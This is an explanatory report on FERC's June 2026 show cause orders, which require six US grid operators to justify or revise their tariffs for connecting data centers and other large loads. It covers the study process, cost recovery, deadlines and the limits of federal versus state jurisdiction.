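# FERC's June 2026 Orders on Connecting Data Centers and Other Large Loads

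## How does a data center get power from the grid, and who sets the rules?

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) is the US agency that regulates interstate electricity transmission and wholesale electricity sales. On June 18, 2026, it issued six parallel orders, one to each regional grid operator under its jurisdiction, questioning whether the operators' rules are adequate for data centers and other very large users of power. Those rules cover only part of how a data center gets power, and utilities, state regulators and private suppliers also make some of the decisions.

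### The grid and the companies that run it

Transmission lines carry electricity in bulk from power plants over long distances, at high voltage because less energy is lost that way. Distribution lines carry it at lower voltage for the last few miles to homes and shops. A large data center usually connects directly to the transmission lines through its own substation.

Engineers measure a customer's power draw in megawatts (MW), and 1,000 MW is a gigawatt (GW). An American home draws a little over one kilowatt on average, so a data center running at 300 MW uses about as much power as 250,000 homes. Developers plan the largest AI campuses to draw 1 GW or more. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents that state's utility customers, put the cost of building a 1 GW data center at about $30 billion. At that rate, a 300 MW site costs about $9 billion, so its owner has a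 strong reason not to let it sit idle waiting for power.

Supply has to match demand at every moment, so planners size the system for the highest demand they expect, the peak, which usually falls on a hot summer afternoon or a cold winter morning. PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and the District of Columbia, expected a peak of about 147,500 MW for the winter of 2026–27 and had 182,426 MW of operational capacity to meet it, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Winter Outlook* (2026). PJM's record summer peak was 165 GW, set in 2006, according to its review of 2025. A 300 MW site is very small compared with these totals, but it can be large for a local utility. AES Ohio, a utility in PJM's area, forecasts over 6.3 GW of new load (the industry's word for demand and for the customers who create it) by 2032, which would nearly triple its present peak, according to FERC's June order to PJM,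 *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). That puts the utility's present peak at roughly 3 GW, so one 300 MW site would add about a tenth to it.

A grid operator directs the flow of power over lines that others own, runs the wholesale markets in which generators sell, and plans the regional grid. FERC regulates six grid operators: PJM, MISO (in the middle of the country), SPP (the central plains), CAISO (California), ISO-NE (New England), and NYISO (New York). According to the FERC staff presentation *RTO/ISO Show Cause Orders*, the six June orders affect 200 million people in over 30 states and nearly two-thirds of the electricity load served at rates under FERC's jurisdiction. Most of Texas has a grid operator outside that jurisdiction.

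Transmission owners build and maintain the high-voltage lines and earn a regulated return on them. Retail utilities deliver power to the final customers and bill them. One company often does both, and in some states it also owns power plants. Other states have split up the business. According to the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission, state law required utilities to separate out generation, and Pennsylvania now relies on the competitive markets that PJM runs under FERC's jurisdiction. The state commission still oversees the distribution utilities.

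### From the first request to full power

A developer who wants to build a 300 MW data center in PJM's area submits the request to the local transmission owner, often a branch of the local utility. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026) notes that PJM has no queue for loads. Each transmission owner does its own studies and sets its own conditions, and some have special procedures for very large customers. In December 2025, for instance, Delmarva Power proposed an application process for customers with a projected load of at least 50 MW.

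The owner's engineers add 300 MW to a computer model of the grid and check for problems, such as lines that would overheat or voltages that would sag if another line failed. Some of the equipment they then call for serves only the data center, like the short line into its substation. The rest is network upgrades. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), the parallel order to California's operator, applies that term to changes or additions to transmission facilities that support the overall system. For example, the data center might create the need for a heavier wire on a line ten miles away, which would also carry other customers' power.

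Upgrades that the owner identifies in this local study enter PJM's plans as the owner's own projects. The owner presents them to a committee of interested parties, who may comment. PJM checks only whether a project would harm the reliability of the wider system, which is known as a "do no harm" test. When several large loads, together with other causes, strain the regional grid, PJM plans a regional project.

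Someone must also buy the right to move power across the grid to the new site. This transmission customer is usually the utility or competitive supplier that sells the data center its electricity. PJM's rules reserve transmission service for an "Eligible Customer", a class made up mainly of utilities, power marketers and generating companies. A retail customer such as a data center qualifies only if it takes transmission as a separate service, which the transmission owner offers either voluntarily or because the state requires it. Most data centers instead buy power from a retail seller, which arranges the transmission and includes its cost in the price. FERC therefore refers repeatedly to transmission service to eligible customers "on behalf of large loads". In California, scheduling coordinators deal with the grid operator for the eligible customers.

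The seller will normally already have network service, which lets a transmission customer use all its generation resources to serve all its load in the region without reserving a path from each plant to each town. The service is firm, so the operator interrupts it only in emergencies. The operator can cut non-firm service whenever the grid runs short of transmission capacity. To supply the data center, the seller tells PJM that it is adding a new load and amends its service agreement. A seller with no service to amend must file a new request, which joins the same queue as proposed power plants and may go through three phases of study.

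The paperwork varies from state to state, but the main agreements look like this:

| Agreement | Signatories | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Construction agreement | Developer and transmission owner | The equipment for the connection, the schedule and the payments |
| Retail service agreement | Data center and its utility or supplier | The amount of power and its price |
| Network service agreement | Utility or supplier, and PJM | Use of the transmission grid |

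When the substation and the essential upgrades are ready, the utility switches the site on. Demand then rises in steps as the operator installs servers. In its forecasts, PJM (2026) assumes that a data center takes at least 36 months after coming online to reach full demand. It also assumes 70% utilization, or 210 MW for a 300 MW request.

From then on, the data center helps pay for the grid through its supplier. Each transmission owner has a revenue requirement, the yearly sum it may collect from transmission customers to cover its costs, including a return on its investment. A formula in PJM's rules converts that sum into a rate per megawatt, and each customer pays the rate multiplied by its demand at the system's peak. As a hypothetical example, an owner with a revenue requirement of $500 million and a peak of 10,000 MW in its zone would charge $50,000 per megawatt a year. A supplier whose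 data center drew 300 MW at the peak would owe $15 million a year for that data center.

### Tariffs, and the two ways to change them

These formulas are in the tariff, which every grid operator files with FERC. It sets the rates, terms and conditions of the operator's service, and the operator must follow it until the filed text changes. Transmission owners have also filed parts of the tariff and keep the right to propose changes to those parts. Many practical details are outside the tariff, in operators' manuals and transmission owners' procedures. This mattered for large loads because PJM's tariff, as FERC observed in June, has no specific provisions for studying them.

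The Federal Power Act of 1935 requires rates and terms to be "just and reasonable" and forbids undue discrimination between customers. Congress gave no formula for "just and reasonable," but FERC and the courts have taken it to mean, roughly, that a utility may recover its prudent costs and a fair return, and that customers should pay no more than that. The standard applies to the wording of rules as well as to prices. In December 2025, FERC found PJM's tariff unjust and unreasonable partly because its terms for data centers built beside power plants were unclear. States keep their authority over retail sales and over where data centers and power plants can be built.

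A tariff can change under either of two sections of the Act. Under section 205, the utility or grid operator proposes the change and must show that the new terms are just and reasonable. It need not show that they are the best available, because several designs can meet that standard. SPP used section 205 for its rules on large loads, which FERC accepted in January 2026.

Under section 206, FERC acts on a complaint or on its own initiative, and must find the existing tariff unlawful before it can put a replacement in force. When FERC opens the case itself, it sets a date, at most five months after it publishes notice of the case, from which it can order refunds to customers who paid too much. These cases can take more than a year. In February 2025, FERC opened its case on data centers beside power plants in PJM. It ruled against the tariff ten months later and was still sending parts of PJM's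 new text back for correction in June 2026.

### Why the ordinary process came under strain

For most of two decades, electricity demand grew little, and a utility could fit a new factory into its routine planning. As late as 2021, PJM expected demand to grow by 0.3% a year. *PJM trims projections of AI-driven electricity demand* (Behr, 2026) reported that PJM's January 2026 forecast was 3.6% a year. *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) found that, across the country, utilities' five-year forecasts of growth in peak demand had risen from 24 GW to 166 GW in three years.

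FERC relied on a forecast, given by PJM's board in August 2025, that peak demand in PJM would grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers responsible for 30 GW. The January 2026 forecast lowered the expected peak by only 875 MW for 2030, but by 4,414 MW, or 2.6%, for 2028. PJM (2026) attributed the lower near-term numbers to new assumptions about electric vehicles and the economy, and to stricter treatment of data center projects. It now wants a firm commitment, such as a construction agreement, for the near-term years, and it discounts less certain projects in later years.

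Even after these cuts, PJM expects a summer peak of 222,106 MW in 2036, 65,733 MW more than in 2026. The median zone grows by 1.6% a year and the fastest by 6.4%, so a few transmission owners face most of the work. Total energy use grows faster than the peak, at 5.3% a year, as expected from customers that run day and night.

There is dispute over how much of this demand will appear. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel objected in October 2025 that utilities' requests to have large loads counted in the 2030 forecast had risen from about 33 GW to 60 GW, and that transmission owners used widely varying standards for which projects to include. Developers may also approach several utilities about the same data center. PJM Inside Lines reports that for the next forecast, due in January 2027, utilities had to ask large customers about duplicate requests, and PJM hired a consultant, Charles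 River Associates, to assess data center demand independently.

Early signs lend some support to the consumer advocate's doubts about that forecast. PJM had initially planned a special purchase of 6,800 MW of generating capacity. It may now need as little as 630 MW because utilities have lowered their large-load forecasts, according to Jefferies analysts cited in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). Still, even if a third of the 30 GW never arrived, the remaining 20 GW would equal the demand of more than sixty 300 MW data centers by 2030.

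Transmission lines take longer to build than data centers. As a rough guide, a developer can finish a data center in two or three years, while a major new line often takes ten because its owner must settle the route, obtain permits from several authorities and acquire the land before construction starts. Smaller upgrades take less time. In June 2026, FERC let SPP offer large loads temporary, interruptible service for up to seven years while they wait for network upgrades or generation, which gives some idea of the gap. PJM has since proposed to shorten the study stage. Howland (2026) reported in November, in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, that PJM wants to review large loads and new generators together in a single one-year study.

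## What did FERC order on June 18, 2026, and by when?

FERC issued a show cause order to each of the six grid operators and the transmission owners in its region. Each order gave them 60 days either to show that their tariff is lawful even though it lacks specific terms for serving large loads, or to explain which changes would fix the problem if FERC ruled against the tariff. The commissioners approved all six orders unanimously, according to POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders All Six Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Rewrite Large-Load Tariffs* (2026).

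Transmission owners had to respond for the parts of the tariff they control, such as their own rates. In PJM's area, FERC left out five municipal or cooperative owners, including East Kentucky Power Cooperative, because the Federal Power Act does not treat them as public utilities. PJM had to respond for their parts of the tariff.

### What a preliminary finding does

In each order, FERC made a preliminary finding that the tariff "appears to be unjust, unreasonable, or unduly discriminatory or preferential." The finding opened a formal case and required the operator and the owners to respond. It did not change any rules, so a developer who had asked for 300 MW in PJM's area in May 2026 faced the same procedures on June 19 as on June 17.

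FERC still has to make a final finding before it can impose new terms. Section 206 puts the burden of proof on FERC, although the name "show cause" suggests that the operator bears it. An operator could therefore successfully defend its tariff, at least on some points.

FERC hoped that the operators would instead propose their own tariff changes under section 205, and it "strongly" encouraged this in the PJM order. If an operator only explained what would fix its tariff, FERC could order something else. Under section 205, FERC would have to accept any lawful text the operator proposed. Commissioner David LaCerte, in a separate statement, called this the advantage of being "first wielder of the pen." He cited *NRG Power Marketing v. FERC*, a 2017 court decision that bars FERC from answering a proposal with a fundamentally different design of its own. FERC could expect reforms sooner through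 section 205 filings, but it would have less control over their content.

A section 205 filing had to identify which of FERC's concerns it addressed and explain how. The Energy Secretary had invited such filings in October 2025, and FERC had done the same in April 2026. Neither PJM nor ISO-NE had made one by June 18, which helps explain why FERC set deadlines.

### Five categories of reform in six regions

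FERC grouped the missing terms into five categories:

1. **Applications and studies:** a clear process for requesting and studying transmission service for a large load, including a look at technologies that get more out of existing lines.
2. **Costs:** public information on the cost of network upgrades for large loads, and agreements that protect other customers if a project shrinks or never opens.
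3. **Co-location:** rates and terms for loads on the generator's side of the grid connection and for loads with generators behind their own meters.
4. **Flexible service:** new transmission services for loads that are willing to limit what they take from the grid.
5. **Nearby generation:** a process for studying generators that serve a co-located load or a large load close by.

The first category includes operating requirements for loads already on the grid. Four of the six operators face all five categories, according to the law firm Baker Botts (2026). The docket numbers below come from Husch Blackwell's *FERC Issues Show Cause Orders to All Six RTOs/ISOs* (2026).

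| Operator | Docket | Categories | What is peculiar to the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | EL26-67 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | A separate case covers the terms for co-location |
| SPP | EL26-68 | 2, 3, 4 and apparently part of 1 | FERC had already accepted SPP's rules on load studies and nearby generation |
| NYISO | EL26-69 | All five | A load study already takes about nine months |
| MISO | EL26-70 | All five | Data center capacity is growing faster than in any other region |
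| CAISO | EL26-71 | All five | CAISO does not sell the standard transmission services, and its owners have separate tariffs |
| ISO-NE | EL26-72 | All five | Few large loads have applied so far |

The PJM order omits the third category because FERC had already ruled on co-location there in December 2025. In that case, FERC told PJM to create three new transmission services for co-located loads, and it settled some of their terms on June 18, the same day it issued the six orders. The new PJM order would extend similar services to flexible loads that are not beside a power plant. Its fifth category still covers the generators that serve co-located loads.

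FERC gave SPP credit for three earlier reforms. In January 2026, it accepted SPP's study process for "high impact large loads" and a faster process for connecting generators within two substations of such a load. On June 5, it accepted SPP's temporary, interruptible service. RMI, an energy research organization, explains that FERC therefore did not ask SPP to address load studies and nearby generation again. However, Commissioner Judy Chang wrote that FERC had found every operator's tariff deficient for lacking rules on alternative transmission technologies, so that part of the first category seems to apply to SPP too.

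The orders to the other four operators are broader because those operators had done less, though their circumstances vary. Day Pitney, a law firm, reports that data center capacity in MISO's region has grown by 43% a year since 2020, enough to multiply it about sixfold in five years. MISO had conceded that its tariff offers no consistent or transparent framework for evaluating large loads, which will make it hard to argue that the tariff needs no change. The Organization of MISO States' *FERC Show Cause Order to MISO* (2026), an outline by the region's state regulators, lists all five categories as areas of discussion.

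In New York, the large number of requests could lengthen a study that already takes about nine months, according to Barclay Damon's *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission Issues Show Cause Orders Regarding Large Load Interconnection*. FERC wants operators and owners to finish such studies in 60 to 90 days. The New York study also does not formally consider whether the region has enough generation for the new load.

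California needed a different approach because CAISO does not offer the network and point-to-point services that FERC's Order No. 888 made standard in 1996. The transmission owners' own tariffs describe how wholesale loads connect there, so FERC directed the order at those tariffs as well as CAISO's. It also named cities such as Anaheim and Riverside, over which its authority is limited, and offered to drop any that asked to leave the case. The California Energy Commission forecasts 1.8 GW of additional data center load in CAISO's area by 2030, far less than the 30 GW forecast for PJM.

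FERC conceded that its concerns "may not be as urgent" in New England as elsewhere. ISO-NE had only a couple of hundred megawatts of large loads in formal study in March 2026. FERC suggested that the lack of a clear process might be holding developers back. New England's high power prices could also be keeping them away, and the order gives little evidence for choosing between the two explanations.

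### The calendar

FERC counted its deadlines from June 18. Three of them fell on a weekend and moved to the following Monday. The state consumer advocates' association, NASUCA (2026), gave the main dates as follows, to which the table adds the deadline for joining a case and the end of the longest possible pause:

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| July 9 (21 days) | Last day for others to ask to join a case as parties |
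| July 20 (30 days) | Each operator reports on its plans for adequate generation |
| August 3 (45 days) | Last day to request an abeyance |
| August 17 (60 days) | Operators and owners respond to the order |
| September 16 | Others comment, if the response came on August 17 |
| November 16 | The longest possible abeyance ends |

The generation report was separate from the tariff response. FERC asked each operator which proposals it was discussing with its members, when they would vote, and when it expected to file the results. FERC also asked about any other work under way to add generating capacity faster. It did not find any tariff unlawful on this subject, even provisionally, so the operators had to supply information and a schedule but did not have to defend their rules.

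The response due in August had to address both the choice between defending and changing the tariff and FERC's questions on points it had not settled. For example, FERC asked what minimum payment a cost recovery agreement should guarantee, and how planners should allow for loads that might choose flexible service. Anyone could then comment within 30 days of the response on whether the existing tariff was lawful or on what should replace it.

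An operator that wanted to write its own section 205 filing could ask FERC to pause the case for up to 90 days from August 17. Requests were due two weeks before the response deadline so that FERC had time to rule. An operator could also ask FERC to pause only the categories it was preparing a filing for, and respond on the rest in August.

FERC did not promise to grant these requests. It expected each one to describe the planned filing fully and explain specifically when it would arrive, and it warned that it would look "with great disfavor" on any attempt to extend the 90 days. *FERC Show Cause Order* (Runge and Czepiel, 2026), a presentation to New England's market participants, gave two options: respond by August 17, or obtain an abeyance and propose tariff changes by November 16. ISO-NE chose the second, received its abeyance on August 14, and filed its proposal on November 13, according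 to ISO New England's *Large Loads Integration Key Project*. By November 19, five of the six operators had submitted tariff reforms, according to *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026).

These dates bind the operators, but FERC set no date for its own final decisions on the six tariffs. A section 205 filing has a clearer schedule because the utility must normally give 60 days' notice before new terms take effect. Terms an operator filed on November 13 could therefore start in mid-January 2027, unless FERC rejected or suspended them, asked for more information, or agreed to a different date.

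### Refunds and existing contracts

FERC set the refund effective date as the earliest day the law allows, which is the day the Federal Register publishes notice of the case. Refunds can cover up to 15 months from that date. If a transmission owner had overcharged a customer by $100,000 a month, for example, the customer could recover at most $1.5 million.

An early date protects customers from losing money while a case is pending. It may matter less here than in an ordinary rate dispute, because FERC's main complaint is that the tariffs lack certain terms. If a flexible service did not exist in 2026, no one overpaid for it, and any refund would be hard to calculate. Refunds seem more plausible where a customer paid for network upgrades under an unlawful method of dividing the costs.

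Developers worried that new rules might disrupt agreements they had already signed. FERC wrote that it did not intend to disrupt existing commercial arrangements and that the reforms should apply only to the future. Any new tariff terms should include a reasonable implementation period and allow time to finish agreements that are "nearing completion" on the day the operator files the terms. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* quotes FERC's view that protecting existing deals is critical to giving investors certainty.

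How far the protection extends is less clear, because FERC did not define "nearing completion" and asked the operators to propose the transition periods. A 300 MW project with signed construction and service agreements should be fairly safe. If the owner has finished its study but the parties are still negotiating the payments, protection depends on the cutoff the operator proposes and FERC accepts. Developers therefore had a reason to finish their paperwork before November, particularly if they expected the new terms to cost them more.

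### Why FERC did not write a national rule

On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright sent FERC an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, the earliest formal stage of making a federal regulation, and asked for final action by April 30, 2026. Under section 403 of the Department of Energy Organization Act, the Secretary can propose a rule and set a time limit, but FERC makes the final decision.

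FERC received more than 3,500 pages of comments. On April 16, two weeks before Wright's deadline, it issued a notice that it would act by the end of June, as Holland & Knight's *FERC to Act on Large Load Interconnection Docket in June* (2026) describes. In the notice, FERC agreed with Wright that the need was urgent and said it would support further progress "where it is needed," which in hindsight was a hint that it might single out particular regions.

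Wright's proposal contained 14 principles, by the count of the law firm McGuireWoods. FERC kept many of its aims in June but changed several of the main terms:

| Point | DOE proposal, October 2025 | FERC orders, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of load | More than 20 MW | 50 MW or more, though an operator may propose its own definition |
| Area | All transmission under FERC's jurisdiction | Six regions |
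| Subject | The load's connection to the transmission grid | Transmission service that a customer buys for the load |
| Network upgrades | The load pays 100% of those assigned to it | Most costs stay in shared rates, with a guaranteed minimum payment |
| Loads that agree to limit their use | A faster study | New transmission services, and a 60-to-90-day target for studying any large load |
| Generation and load together | At the same connection point | Also up to about two substations apart |
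| Adequate generation | No express provision | A report from each operator within 30 days |

The higher threshold spares smaller factories and data centers from the new procedures. Some commenters suggested much higher thresholds, up to 250 MW, according to the National Law Review's *FERC Issues Show Cause Order on Large Load Interconnection Reforms* (2026). FERC's threshold matches the one SPP already uses for loads connected above 69 kilovolts.

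The change on costs matters more to other customers. Under Wright's principle, a data center would have paid for all the upgrades that its study assigned to it. Commissioner Lindsay See wrote that the June orders continue FERC's policy of including most upgrade costs in the rate that transmission customers share. The cost recovery agreement would guard against the main risk of that policy, which is that a data center never arrives to pay its share. A developer would probably prefer FERC's version because it avoids a large upfront bill for upgrades, though Wright's would have given existing customers more certainty.

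FERC also claimed less authority than Wright had wanted, largely confining itself to transmission service and the studies behind it. Chang noted that FERC had not made the "broad assertion" of jurisdiction in his proposal, and she hoped this would reassure the states.

One reason Chairman Laura Swett gave for choosing individual orders was that the regions differed more than they had in October. SPP had new rules in force, PJM was revising its terms for co-location, and other operators had barely begun. A national rule would have had to make exceptions for all of them. Swett relied on *SEC v. Chenery*, a 1947 Supreme Court decision that lets an agency choose between a general rule and individual orders.

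Her second reason was speed. To adopt a rule, FERC would have had to publish a formal proposal, take comments, issue the rule, consider requests to change it, and review each operator's plan for complying. Swett pointed to two earlier rules. FERC began work on Order No. 2023, which reformed the process for connecting generators, in July 2021, and compliance was still incomplete in June 2026. In 2016, it proposed Order No. 2222, which opened wholesale markets to groups of small resources such as home batteries. Compliance filings arguably ended only in May 2026, and some operators have not yet implemented the rule.

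Swett admitted that a rule on large loads might not take as long. FERC's case on co-location in PJM, a closer comparison, was still open after 16 months, so individual orders are not necessarily quick either. The November filings could shorten the process if FERC accepts them without major changes. If it rejects them, it will have to go back to proving that each tariff is unlawful.

Separate orders also have some legal advantages. FERC can build a record on each tariff, which makes its findings harder to attack as generalizations. If a court overturned its decision on cost recovery agreements in New York, for instance, the decision on MISO could survive. But all six orders rest on the same reading of the Federal Power Act, so a defeat on that question would weaken them all. Opponents would have difficulty getting a court to review the June orders, since courts generally wait for a final decision.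 They will have a better opportunity when FERC accepts an operator's filing or imposes replacement terms, although they must first ask FERC for a rehearing.

All five commissioners wrote concurrences, which differ in tone toward the operators. David Rosner described the orders as the start of a dialogue and welcomed any other ways operators could find to protect consumers. Commissioner See emphasized the role of the states and asked whether the cost information in the orders would be enough for state regulators. LaCerte was blunter, saying he was prepared to play "jurisdictional hardball" and that FERC would dictate a solution if an operator failed to offer an adequate one. *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026) highlights this warning, which LaCerte called a statement of duty and not a threat.

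Chang raised a practical drawback of the procedure. These are contested cases, so the rules on private communication limit what commissioners can discuss informally with the parties, including state regulators. In a rulemaking, they would have been freer to ask how a region's procedures actually work. FERC therefore depends heavily on written filings, and Chang urged everyone with a stake in the outcome to take part. Large utilities and data center companies can easily take part in all six cases at once, but a small consumer advocate's office may have to choose one.

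### Utilities outside the six regions

More than a third of the load served at rates under FERC's jurisdiction is outside the six regions. Most of the Southeast and much of the West have no regional grid operator. Utilities there run their own transmission systems under their own tariffs. Atlanta and Phoenix, two of the country's larger data center markets, are in such areas.

Gravel2Gavel's *FERC Issues Show-Cause Orders*, an analysis on a law firm's blog, credits FERC with avoiding the delay of a rulemaking but criticizes the orders for missing much of the West and Southwest, where data centers are multiplying quickly. The June orders give a developer in Arizona no promise of a faster study and an Arizona utility's customers no cost recovery agreement. State regulators may provide similar protections, but they face no federal deadline.

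Power for Tomorrow, a group that promotes the regulated utility model common in those states, approved of FERC's choice. Its president, Brad Viator, said FERC was wise to focus on "what's broken in the markets." The argument has some basis, because one company can coordinate generation and transmission more easily than several can. It is also convenient for utilities that would rather avoid new federal requirements, and it leaves open who pays if a data center never materializes, which is a risk under either model.

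Swett called the six regions a prudent first step and wrote that she was "under no illusion" that the problems stopped at their borders. She, Rosner and FERC's staff encouraged other utilities to propose their own reforms under section 205. The invitation has no deadline or penalty, much like the one that PJM and ISO-NE did not act on before June. FERC could open section 206 cases against individual utilities or return to a national rule. According to the staff presentation, FERC has kept Wright's proposal open in docket RM26-4 for possible further action.

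## Where does federal authority over large loads stop?

FERC can regulate only what Congress has assigned to it. In the June orders, it claimed authority over the transmission service that a supplier buys for a data center, including the study that precedes it. It left states to regulate the sale of electricity to the data center. FERC avoided a general ruling on who has authority over the data center's own connection to the grid.

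### How Congress divided the work

The division between federal and state authority goes back to a Rhode Island power plant that sold electricity to a company in Massachusetts. Rhode Island tried to regulate the price, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1927 that a state could not burden interstate commerce this way. No federal agency regulated such sales either. Congress closed this "Attleboro gap" with the Federal Power Act of 1935. The name comes from the Massachusetts city that used the power.

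In section 201 of the Federal Power Act, Congress gave FERC authority over the transmission of electricity in interstate commerce and over wholesale sales, in which the buyer resells the power. Congress excluded all other sales and, in general, facilities used for generation and local distribution. It also limited federal regulation to matters that the states do not regulate.

Transmission can count as interstate even on a line that lies entirely within one state, because power from plants in different states mixes on a connected grid. FERC therefore regulates transmission over a line that lies entirely within Pennsylvania. Most of Texas is an exception because its grid is largely separate from those of other states.

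A data center buys electricity for its own use, so the purchase is a retail sale under state authority. But the power usually reaches it over interstate transmission lines, which FERC regulates.

### FERC's argument

In the PJM order, FERC reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Congress gave FERC authority over interstate transmission and told it to keep transmission rates, and practices that directly affect them, just and reasonable.
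2. Before an operator can provide transmission service for a large load, someone must study whether the grid can carry the extra power and which network upgrades it would need.
3. The cost of those upgrades enters the rates that transmission customers pay.
4. The study therefore directly affects transmission rates, and FERC may require the tariff to contain clear and fair rules for it.

Van Ness Feldman's *FERC Acts on Large Load Integration* (2026) calls this one of FERC's most explicit statements on the division between federal and state authority over large loads.

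The study can affect rates. In a hypothetical case, one engineer finds that a 300 MW request needs a new $100 million line, while another finds that $40 million of better equipment on an existing line would be enough. The transmission owner adds the cost of whichever solution it builds to its revenue requirement, so if it builds the new line, other transmission customers pay part of the extra $60 million.

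FERC extended the same reasoning to some contracts that data centers sign. If a data center guarantees payments toward a transmission owner's revenue requirement, FERC wants the owner to file the agreement, even if the data center is not a transmission customer. FERC added that it did not mean to interfere with state measures that protect retail customers.

The argument about rates does not cover everything FERC wants in a study. The final report would also list "Direct Assignment Facilities," equipment that serves a single customer at that customer's expense, so its cost stays out of the shared rate. For this equipment, FERC has to rely on a second argument, that the study is an "essential component" of transmission service itself. That argument is reasonable, since an operator cannot responsibly promise to deliver power without checking that the lines have enough capacity. But it also brings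 FERC close to regulating the data center's own connection, because the same study may cover the short line into the data center's substation.

FERC has a firmer basis for its proposals on power plants near large loads. Its Order No. 2003 standardized how large generators connect to the transmission grid, and a federal appeals court upheld that order in 2007. FERC reasoned that it keeps its authority over these connections when a generator plans to serve a data center next door.

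### The Supreme Court cases behind it

*New York v. FERC* (2002) concerned Order No. 888, the FERC rule that made utilities open their transmission lines to competitors. Some states had begun to let retail customers choose their electricity supplier, so a customer might buy transmission separately from energy, an arrangement called unbundled service. In a bundled sale, the customer pays its utility one price for energy and delivery. FERC had claimed authority over unbundled retail transmission but had left the transmission part of bundled sales alone. New York argued that FERC had no authority over unbundled retail transmission, while Enron, then a large power trader, argued that FERC should have regulated transmission in bundled sales too.

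The Court sided with FERC against both. It found no language in the Act that limits FERC's transmission authority to the wholesale market, so FERC may regulate unbundled transmission even when the buyer uses the power itself. The Court also accepted FERC's choice not to regulate bundled transmission, without ruling that FERC lacked the power to do so. Three justices, dissenting in part, would have gone further. Power Line's *Setting Standards* (2026) notes that they treated FERC's jurisdiction over interstate transmission as unqualified, and that the Department of Energy cited their dissent to support the DOE proposal.

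*FERC v. Electric Power Supply Association* (2016) was about demand response, in which grid operators pay electricity users to cut consumption when power is scarce or expensive. FERC had required operators to pay these users the same price they paid generators. Generating companies objected that FERC was regulating retail customers. The Supreme Court upheld the rule because the payments directly affected wholesale prices.

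The Court set two limits, however. An indirect effect on rates does not give FERC authority over a practice, since FERC could then regulate the markets for steel and labor, which also influence the cost of power. FERC also may not regulate retail sales themselves, however strongly they affect wholesale prices. The Court gave the far-fetched example of a federal order that every consumer buy a certain amount of electricity, which would be unlawful even though it would change wholesale prices.

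A rule on transmission studies should satisfy the direct-effect requirement, because the study determines costs that go into the rate. The ban on regulating retail sales is a greater risk for FERC. A state could argue that the study is the first stage of connecting a retail customer. It could also point out that demand response was voluntary and that FERC let state regulators keep their customers out of it. FERC offered no similar veto over its proposed study rules. Judges will also decide for themselves what the Act means, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws.

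### What FERC left to the states

FERC wrote that nothing in the PJM order "is intended to intrude upon state authority over retail service." It acknowledged several state powers, which the table lists alongside the powers FERC claims for itself.

| Decision about a new data center | Who regulates it |
|---|---|
| How operators and owners study transmission service for it | FERC |
| Which upgrade costs go into transmission rates | FERC |
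| How a nearby power plant connects to the transmission grid | FERC |
| The terms on which it buys electricity | State |
| Which companies may sell electricity to it | State |
| Where the developer may build it | State and local authorities |
| What mix of power plants the state relies on | State |
| How retail customers divide the transmission charges | State |
| The terms of its own physical connection | States and utilities in practice; FERC has made no general ruling |

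These powers can decide whether a project goes ahead. For instance, if state law allows only the local utility to sell to retail customers, a data center cannot buy power directly from an independent generator. A faster transmission study also doesn't help a developer who cannot get a building permit.

States have been using their authority over retail terms. In November 2025, the national association of state regulators counted at least 20 states with approved or pending special tariffs or similar measures for large loads. By June 2026, according to Commissioner Rosner, regulators in more than half of the country had adopted such tariffs. These tariffs may require a minimum contract length or a financial commitment. White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules* (2026) points out that states still hold the main tools for preventing other retail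 customers from subsidizing data centers.

### The broader claim in the DOE proposal

Energy Secretary Wright wanted FERC to regulate the connection of large loads directly. He conceded in his letter (Department of Energy, 2025) that FERC had not historically exerted jurisdiction over load connections, but he argued that it could when a large load connects to the interstate transmission system.

Gibson Dunn's *Secretary of Energy Directs FERC to Initiate Rulemaking to Expedite Data Center* (2025) explains two of Energy Secretary Wright's grounds for federal authority over large-load connections. First, he argued that large loads need standard connection procedures, just as power plants do. FERC had justified Order No. 2003, its rule for power plants, by calling such procedures a critical component of open access to transmission. Second, he argued that connecting large loads directly affects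 wholesale electricity prices.

On this theory, FERC could write a standard contract between the data center and the transmission owner, with federal terms for deposits, deadlines and payments. But under the June orders, a data center in PJM's area could have a federally regulated transmission study and still sign a connection agreement on terms set by its utility or state.

The analogy with power plants is imperfect because a power plant usually connects to sell at wholesale, which FERC regulates, while a data center connects to buy at retail. FERC cited earlier decisions in which it had regulated the connection of loads, but it described these as wholesale loads, meaning customers that resell the power. Those decisions therefore offer limited support for federal control over a data center's connection. The law firm Bracewell (2025) called Wright's position more aggressive than any FERC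 had been willing to take and said it might not survive in court.

FERC neither adopted nor rejected the theory, writing that it "need not comprehensively address" its jurisdiction over other aspects of adding large loads at this time. Commissioner LaCerte's threat of "jurisdictional hardball" relies on authority that FERC left unused. He wrote that FERC had shown "considerable restraint" and cited *New York v. FERC* as support for FERC's broad power over transmission. FERC could therefore claim broader jurisdiction if an operator's proposals fall short, but it might lose in court.

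### The states' objections

State regulators made their main objections in November and December 2025, in response to the DOE proposal. Some of those objections have less force against the narrower June orders.

*Initial Comments of the National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners* (2025) gives the fullest version of this argument. NARUC, which represents state utility commissions, argued that authority over retail service includes authority over connecting retail customers. It cited section 212(h) of the Act, which bars FERC from ordering a utility to provide transmission directly to an end user. It also argued that by not claiming authority over these connections in the past, FERC had in effect recognized that it belonged to the states. The last point is fairly weak, since an agency can have a power and choose not to use it.

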